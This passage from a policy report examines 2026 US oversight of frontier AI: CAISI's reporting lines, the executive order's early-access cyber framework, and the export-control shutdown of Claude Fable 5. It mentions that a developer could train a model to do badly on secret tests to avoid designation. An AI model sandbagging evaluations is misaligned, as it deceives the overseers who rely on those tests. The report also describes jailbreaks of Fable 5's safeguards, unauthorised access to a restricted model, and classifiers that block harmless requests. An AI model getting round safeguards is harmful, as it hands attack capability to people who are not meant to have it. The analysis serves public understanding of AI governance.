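In October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said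 that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions on AI.

A month later, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former officials said CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre officially remains part of the Commerce Department. An informal line of command is harder to oversee than a formal one, because Congress and the courts may not be able to tell who gave an instruction.

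Critics fear that the White House will politicise decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter to be handled in secret. He wanted the government to explain such decisions publicly because they also affect consumers and civil rights.

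Others expect closeness to power to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its recent history partly supports them. Transformer reports that CAISI tested the model involved in the June export-control dispute days before the government forced it offline, but that its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the outcome. The president's advisers and several business leaders had more influence. Even an independent tester is no safeguard if nobody consults it. The British institute still publishes its findings although its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, so access to power need not silence a tester.

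However, CAISI's staff would now answer to one of the officials who told them to stop publishing. Critics have a well-documented case that the White House suppresses findings, but so far no evidence that it alters them. CAISI's reports on Chinese models include favourable results that a propagandist would have left out. In September 2025 Lutnick used the DeepSeek evaluation to claim that "American AI dominates", and the report did find that a comparable American model cost 35% less on average. But seven months later, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's new model was cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven tests. In July it judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

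These reports appeared before the October plan, so they show what the staff did under the earlier arrangement. If CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders will be unable to check whether the new arrangement has changed its conclusions. Regular publication would therefore protect its independence better than its position within the government. Developers would benefit too, because a favourable result is worth little if the public distrusts the tester. OpenAI has pressed the government to keep CAISI and increase its funding, and companies may well prefer a civilian tester to security officials who are quicker to call a model dangerous.

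Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asks what government testing is for if the largest developers are also hiring outside evaluators. One answer is that a company can dismiss an evaluator it has hired or limit what that evaluator sees. A company can also withdraw from its agreement with CAISI, but it can't replace the US government with a more lenient one. Private testers also can't normally use classified knowledge about weapons.

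### The five questions

CAISI tests models from the five developers before release, but the public doesn't know how many releases it misses. It tests Chinese open-weight models after release.

The centre cannot stop or delay a release. As Transformer points out, neither the developers nor the rest of the government has a legal duty to act on its findings. When the government intervened against a model in June 2026, it used export powers held by a different part of the Commerce Department.

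NIST has announced no penalty for developers that refuse to cooperate with CAISI, but refusing may have become riskier since the agreements began. In 2024, a company that refused would have been turning down a measurement agency. If CAISI's leaders work for the White House, a company that refuses now is turning down people who can advise the president to cancel contracts or restrict a model. This could make the agreements harder to leave even if their text stays the same.

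Developers know some of CAISI's tests and how it calculates its scores, but there is no published score at which a model counts as too dangerous to release. CAISI doesn't decide whether a model is released, so a developer has no decision to appeal. A company that thinks a test was unfair can argue with the testers, but while the reports remain unpublished, it can't cite how they treated other companies.

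## The White House framework for early access to models

CAISI tests the models that developers agree to submit. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a second channel, run mainly by security officials, for models that are especially good at hacking. He did so after Anthropic built a model that the company considered too dangerous to sell to the public.

### Claude Mythos Preview

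In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing attacks that exploit them. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could start using it before attackers had anything similar.

The dozen founding partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, according to the blog post *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). About 40 more organisations joined later, and in June Anthropic widened the programme to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

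Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. In testing, it also produced 181 working attacks on the Firefox browser, according to Particle News' *US will test frontier AI before release as security reviews expand*. These are Anthropic's own figures, but outsiders, including CAISI and UK AISI, have also tested the model.

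The blog post reports that members of a Discord group got around the restriction by guessing the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits and using a contractor's access. A restricted release is harder to protect with 150 partners than with 12, because each partner brings its own staff and contractors.

### From a draft to an order

The White House responded within weeks. By early May its cyber office was working on a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). People at the leading AI companies told Axios they were cooperating. Axios said the companies saw partnership with the government as a way to avoid harsher measures.

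Officials then prepared an executive order and began describing it to companies on 19 May. Under the draft, developers would have given the government access to new models 90 days before their public release, as ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reported. They would also have kept officials informed about upcoming models. The press reported that the signing could happen as early as 21 May, but it did not go ahead. A White House spokesperson had dismissed the reports as speculation.

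On 2 June Trump signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409. It contains no general request for updates on future models, and it shortens the draft's 90 days to "up to 30". The Treasury leads the order's new clearinghouse for software flaws, a job the draft had reportedly given to the Pentagon.

### Section 3, step by step

The framework for early access comes from section 3 of Trump's order, as printed in the Federal Register. The Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, had 60 days to build it. They had to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, but Commerce leads none of the work.

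The agencies first develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. They also set the threshold for covered frontier models, with the NSA's director making the decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own result.

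The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework even if it could give excellent guidance on making a pathogen. Biological and chemical testing therefore remains with CAISI, UK AISI and the companies.

A developer that wants to take part can ask the government during a model's development whether the model is covered. The threshold is secret, so asking may be the only way to find out. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and permitted use.

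Those 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Many reports missed this. Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* described a review of up to 30 days before wider release, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) described previews before models reach the public. The law firm Fenwick correctly states in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the government sees the model first, then the trusted partners, then everyone else.

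The developer and the government select the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Section 3 ends with the clause stating that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. The administration gave up little by including it. Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have created a licence through this order, because the order relies on no statute that would permit one. Still, a developer can quote the clause if an official claims that section 3 requires permission.

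### A sample calendar

Suppose a developer wants to put a new model on general sale on 1 April 2027 and plans to give it to trusted partners a month earlier. If the developer uses the whole framework, the release might run like this:

| Date | Step | What the order fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The developer asks whether its unfinished model is covered | No deadline for the government's answer |
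| 30 January | The government gets access | Up to 30 days before the partners |
| 1 March | Trusted partners get access | The developer and the government choose them together |
| 1 April | The model goes on general sale | No minimum or maximum wait after the partners' release |

The government first gets the model 61 days before the public does. If the 30 days ran up to general release, as many people believed, the government would first get the model on 2 March, too late to act before the partners had it.

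The cut from 90 days in the draft to 30 in the order is therefore smaller than it looks. If the partner stage lasted 60 days, the government would again have the model 90 days before the public, and if it lasted 12 days, the government would have it 42 days before. The order doesn't set a length for this stage, so whoever controls it determines most of the delay.

It is also unclear what happens if the testers haven't finished by 1 March. The order gives them no right to an extension, and the developer may go ahead, but officials could still ask for more time or for a longer partner stage instead.

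### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

The government asked OpenAI to limit a model's release before the framework existed. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked for a staggered release of GPT-5.6, The Information reported. It came from two White House offices, Sean Cairncross's cyber office and the science and technology office that Michael Kratsios directs. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), it was the first time the US government had asked an American company in advance to restrict a model's launch.

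Neither of these offices leads the framework under the order. Senior CAISI staff were later due to report to the heads of the two offices.

OpenAI started a limited preview of its flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, on 26 June. Bloomberg counted 20 partners with access through Amazon's cloud, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. OpenAI described Terra as roughly equal to the existing GPT-5.5, so the preview also restricted access to a model whose general abilities were not new.

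Accounts conflict on how much say the government had over the 20 partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had shared their participation with the government. Axios' source described them as government-approved. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

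A company that sends officials a list of customers is giving notice, but if officials can remove names from it, the company needs their permission for each customer. Altman was in a position to know which arrangement applied, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own staff. But his remark reached the public second-hand, and OpenAI used milder words in public.

The company also attributed the limited launch to the government's request and to uncertainty about the model's abilities. In OpenAI's tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack on its own, which kept it below the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI added that such thresholds can't anticipate every way of using a model, and cited this as a reason for a phased release.

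The request probably caused OpenAI to change its launch plans. In a public post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch and called the change "bad news". OpenAI said it did not want this kind of access process to become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. It agreed to a short delay as the quickest route to a general release.

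OpenAI's objection has some force. A restricted release helps the chosen defenders while the others have to wait. But attackers have to wait too, so the excluded defenders lose out only if attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. They may be able to. On 17 July Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, unveiled Kimi K3, which largely matched GPT-5.6, and the framework gives the US government no power over a Chinese developer's release. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, warned in response that other countries "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down".

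The administration lifted the restrictions on GPT-5.6 around 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). A White House official disputed that the government had approved the release, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

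That describes the order accurately but is a poor account of what happened to GPT-5.6. OpenAI planned one kind of launch, carried out a different one at the government's request, and then waited for the government before going further. The official may have meant that OpenAI could lawfully have ignored the request, which seems to be true.

### Gold Eagle

A week later the administration launched its clearinghouse for software flaws under the name Gold Eagle. The order gives it the modest job of coordinating the search for flaws so that organisations don't duplicate each other's work, checking that the flaws are real, and helping distribute the fixes. Companies join voluntarily.

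CNBC's sources described a more powerful clearinghouse. One said it would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models, according to a report republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The government would have to explicitly approve each partner before it received a future model, according to the report, which left the future of Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, in doubt. A White House official again replied that everything was voluntary.

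CNBC's two sources and the official were all anonymous. The treatment of GPT-5.6 makes the sources' account more believable, but it doesn't confirm that approval became a standing rule. The order gives the clearinghouse no authority to choose anyone's customers. Funding may also limit what the clearinghouse can do. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it for 2027.

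### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said the framework was final. An official said the White House had met the 1 August deadline and was holding talks on the next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House did not release the document, the measures it would use in testing or the date when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not disclose who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

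CBS News (2026) reported that the document was still unpublished on 10 September, and Conner found the same in mid-October. The White House does not appear to have released it since. Companies that helped design it presumably know what it contains, but a start-up with a strong new model or a hospital that wants to be a trusted partner may not.

Open-weight models fall outside the review, according to クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), a column in a Japanese trade publication. The order contains no such exception, so if the column is right, the exception would have to come from the secret framework or from the way officials apply it. It would leave out the models for which early warning is most valuable, since developers can't patch downloaded copies.

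### Releases since August

No model is publicly confirmed to have gone through the finished framework. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the most likely candidate. It is the first model OpenAI has placed at its "critical" cyber level, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests, then launched it on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Paying ChatGPT customers were to get access within days. The blog post on Astra reports that the version on general sale reviews code and fixes flaws but refuses to write even a demonstration attack. OpenAI gave the full version first to a small group that included the US government.

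This looks much like the sequence in the order, with the government and selected partners getting access before the public. But the "critical" rating gave OpenAI its own reason for caution, and Anthropic had staged the launch of Mythos Preview in a similar way before the order existed. It is unconfirmed whether the NSA designated Astra, whether the government had its 30 days, or whether officials asked for the staged launch. It is also unclear whether Claude Fable 5.1 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon went through the framework, or whether the government asked for a staged launch of either.

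A company can also restrict a capability instead of a whole model, as with Astra. Most customers could have Astra within days, while only trusted testers had access to its most dangerous part. Everyone outside the GPT-5.6 preview had to wait for the whole model. Restricting only a capability is much less disruptive for ordinary users, provided that the safeguards on the public version hold.

### Who checks the NSA?

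In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is faulty, nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to notice. For example, the test might be so easy that the framework covers models that pose little danger, or it might miss a kind of attack at which a new model excels.

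The order is loosely worded on this point. It names the director in a sentence that follows an instruction to set the threshold, but a later clause leaves it to "the Federal Government" to determine whether a particular model is covered. Liu's reading is still the natural one, because the order names nobody else to make that determination.

Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards independently. These centres have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that the extra assessment would take time and resources but considers this manageable.

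The centres would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers, because they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor might still find technical errors, and a developer would probably accept a disputed designation more readily if a second team had reached the same conclusion.

The NSA may also want to use the models it assesses. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency that hopes to use a model in its own operations has a reason to learn more about it during the 30 days than a safety test requires. The order calls for limits on how officials use a model during this period, but any limits are in the unpublished part.

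The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them and escape designation. If the tasks were based on real, unrepaired flaws, publishing them would reveal to foreign governments what the NSA knows. Spies could also use a public list of covered models to identify the ones most worth stealing.

None of these reasons applies to the rules for choosing trusted partners. Early access is valuable. A bank that can use a new model to search its systems for security flaws weeks before its competitors is safer than they are, and a software company might be the first to build a product on it. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, which the government could do without revealing any test questions.

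Without criteria, officials could reward friends and nobody would know. Writing for the Center for American Progress, Conner gives the hypothetical example of a president who grants the Republican National Committee early access before an election and denies it to the Democrats. No such case has come to light, but favouritism is a plausible worry because the administration had already tried to cut Anthropic off from government business after a contract dispute. Several senators have written to the administration asking for information about the framework.

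### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories include Meta, which is not among the five developers with CAISI agreements, but not Microsoft, which has one.

The accord is one page long. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, and a team that makes sure these controls work. An outside auditor and an independent committee of the company's board provide further checks. The controls cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems by themselves, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord therefore covers more than the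 June framework, which deals only with hacking. But it gives the government no new role in testing, and Trump described the approach as self-policing.

MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* reported that Trump also called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally binding, though it may have legal effects later. The law firm Arnold & Porter suggests in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments like these can come to define reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court deciding whether a developer had been careless might then ask why the developer had no outside auditor when its main competitors did.

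Bill Wright of Everpure told MeriTalk that the auditors need the underlying records, including those showing what data a company used to train a model, how the model changed over time and what it did once customers had it. Everpure sells data storage, so Wright has a commercial interest in record-keeping, but he is right that an auditor who sees only a company's summary can check little more than whether its figures add up.

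At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies promised to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026) reported that the companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. These dates let outsiders at least check whether each company has hired an auditor, which is more than they can check about the June framework.

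Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It brings together senior officials from several agencies to coordinate federal AI policy, and is due to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. It will consult companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Its announced role does not include testing models or approving releases.

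Crowell & Moring sees the accord as a move towards lighter regulation, unlike the June order. That is true of the accord's contents, but the accord did not replace the order. A developer can now hire its own auditor under the accord, and the White House can still contact it about its next launch.

### The five questions

Under the framework, the government reviews a model before even selected customers have it, earlier than under any previous American arrangement. The review covers only models that cross the cyber threshold and whose developers choose to take part.

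The order gives the government no power to stop or delay a release, but a government request still delayed the general release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied while saying that it disliked the process, so its own judgement of the risk was not its only reason for complying.

The order sets no penalty for staying out. However, OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after the export-control order against Claude Fable 5. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published a commentary, *What Should Be Done* (2026), that presented the two events as proof that the testing programme had been involuntary from the start. The events are strong evidence of pressure, but no developer is known to have tested that pressure by refusing a request to stage a release.

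The framework has criteria, but the threshold for coverage is classified and the rest is unpublished. A developer may learn whether its model is covered by asking, but by then it has already spent most of its training budget. It can't look up the criteria for accepting a customer as a trusted partner.

There is no appeal. By the White House's account officials never grant permission, so they also never refuse it.

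## The export-control order against Claude Fable 5

For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic needed a government licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The National Law Review calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. In July, less than a month after the Commerce Department told Anthropic to apply for permission, a White House official insisted that no company needs permission to release a model.

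### Testing before the launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. Fable 5 was the version for everyone else, so its safeguards had to block hacking skills that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell to the public. In the month before the launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards.

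The most important safeguards were classifiers that block risky requests about cybersecurity. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well, with a wider safety margin than in any earlier launch. Someone who slightly fools the classifiers should get only answers from within that margin, which are unlikely to help an attacker. Many users complained that the model refuses some reasonable requests.

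The US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic says the tests showed that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any model already on the market, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. If so, officials were already treating the release as needing their consent. But the source was anonymous and on Anthropic's side, and "approval" may have meant only that the testers raised no objection.

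### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic launched both models on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough to release a model of this class to the public.

The events leading to the order began when researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells its models, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak that day, but stressed that he was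 worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

On Friday 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). By 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

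Amazon's warning was probably not the only reason. Relations were already bad because of the Pentagon dispute, and officials were uneasy about who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, but Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. SK Telecom, which other reports named as the firm, denied any link with China. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5's launch.

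These worries help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model has fewer safeguards by design and goes only to selected partners, so suspicion about those partners is a better reason to withdraw it than a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards.

### Export licences and the nationality rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses. It normally publishes a list of items that need a licence, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic applied to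 all foreigners worldwide.

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company in Texas shows controlled blueprints to an engineer from India in its own office, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or permanent residents. If using a model counts in the same way, letting a Canadian student in Boston ask Fable 5 a question is an export to Canada. The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that this could shut out some of the people needed to repair the model.

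The order still allowed Anthropic to serve Americans, but an online service can use an internet address only to estimate a user's location, not to determine their nationality. Checking account holders' passports would not have been enough either. Many businesses build Claude into their own products and internal tools, so a request may come from a customer's software on behalf of someone unknown to Anthropic. Each of those businesses would have had to sort its own users by nationality. Mistakes carried criminal penalties and there was no time to build such a system, so Anthropic could comply reliably only by closing the service.

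### The legal authority and its weak points

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

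First, lawyers doubt that using a model is an export. The deemed-export rule applies to a "release" of technology or source code, and users of Fable 5 see its answers but never its weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring remote access under export controls. The bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

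The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply is unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule excludes the machine-readable version of ordinary software even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing that version a release, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one.

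Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which may include software for cyberattacks. An answer containing attack code could therefore itself be an export, since it does leave Anthropic's servers. But Lutnick's letter controlled the models as a whole, including their answers about poetry and tax returns, and identified no controlled item that their answers would help build.

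Anthropic has an argument with a similar weakness. The regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and Harvard Law Review says the company could plausibly rely on this exemption. But if users never receive the model's technology, it is hard to argue that Anthropic has made that technology widely available.

The second provision also fits the order badly, because it concerns military intelligence users in a short list of countries, while the order applied worldwide and included civilians. According to iTnews, Lutnick asserted a risk that the models would be diverted to such military intelligence users, but Harvard Law Review notes that he didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models would make possible. Mayer Brown considers the risk plausible, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but finds no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide rule. Four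 members of Congress from both parties also questioned the procedure, asking Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation and public notice process that they say the 2018 act requires before the department controls an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

Opinions differ on the order as a whole. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless argues for the government that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Loveless is right about the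 law's purpose, but its wording still has to cover what Anthropic was doing, and the critics have the better case on that point.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. A court could have settled the question, but Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, and courts seldom rule on an order that is no longer in force.

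### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

The administration and Anthropic gave very different accounts of the events. The administration's account comes mainly from its adviser David Sacks, whom Rozenshtein quotes. Anthropic's comes from its own statements and from CEPA, a foreign policy think tank.

| | The administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak made possible | "operability of a cyber weapon" | routine defensive work on minor flaws |
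| Why it mattered | it unlocked dangerous capabilities in Fable 5 | it mattered little, because weaker models could do the same |
| The warning | officials asked for a fix or a withdrawal, and Anthropic refused | officials gave a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details |
| Anthropic's priorities | the company put its consumer product ahead of safety | the company had strong safeguards and never claimed they were perfect |

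Anthropic later reported that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Withdrawing Fable 5 therefore did almost nothing to stop attackers from using AI to find these particular flaws or write that code.

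But this shows only that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find. On 12 June Anthropic had described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic also says its most capable version finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. On better-protected software, the same request might therefore reveal flaws that Haiku would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its strongest models, but its published comparison covers only Amazon's examples. Testing harder targets would provide much stronger evidence. The government has released no evidence to support the phrase "cyber weapon".

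Security specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. On 14 June more than 80 of them, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Many signatories presumably wanted to use the model for defence, but they also knew what attackers could already do without it.

Both sides agree that on 12 June the government demanded that Anthropic fix or withdraw the models, and that Anthropic didn't withdraw them immediately. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, so it can't have come as a complete surprise. But the 90-minute deadline was very short, since even Anthropic's quick classifier repairs in 2025 could take days to deploy.

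Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

1. How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
2. For how many kinds of attack does it work?
3. How little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
4. How easily can someone find out about it?

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, but it might score higher on the third if a simple request was enough. So an official who cares most about ease of use and an engineer who cares most about new capability could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

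### The return of the models

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many outside experts think no developer can currently build.

Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June, when he lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex to his letter, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The list covered more than a hundred companies and some government agencies (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026), and Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5 remained under the order. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, to users the government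 had chosen, which again suggests that officials cared at least as much about who had the model as about the jailbreak.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations. It said it was still coordinating with the government about its other partners, in the US and abroad, although it no longer needed a licence to serve them.

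### The repaired classifier

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic.

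A 99% block rate is less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic also monitors for repeated misuse, so the true risk could be much lower. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique Amazon reported, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop a new one.

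The repair made Fable 5 less useful to ordinary programmers, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for this increase, so outsiders can't judge whether the repair was worth the added inconvenience, particularly if Anthropic is right that the original flaw was minor.

It is not entirely clear whether the government made the classifier a condition of lifting the order. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. None of them mentions a classifier.

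Even so, it was very probably a condition in practice. The government had demanded a fix on 12 June. Sacks then wrote that he hoped Anthropic would remedy the problem so that the government could lift the control, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic worked closely with officials to build the classifier, and CAISI tested it. Lutnick also wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted by News Anyway, and the word "now" suggests that something had changed. But Fortune (2026) reported that he publicly described the outcome much more vaguely, as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Another developer couldn't tell from this how good a repair has to be.

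### What the case proves

Government testers helped red-team Fable 5 before its launch, but this did not stop the same government from forcing it offline three days after launch. The testers had found no universal jailbreak, and Anthropic maintains that Amazon's technique wasn't one either, so the order doesn't show that the testers did poor work. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find narrower jailbreaks. But there was no rule on which kind of jailbreak would justify withdrawing a model, so Anthropic could not rely on a good test result when officials took a narrow jailbreak more seriously than it did.

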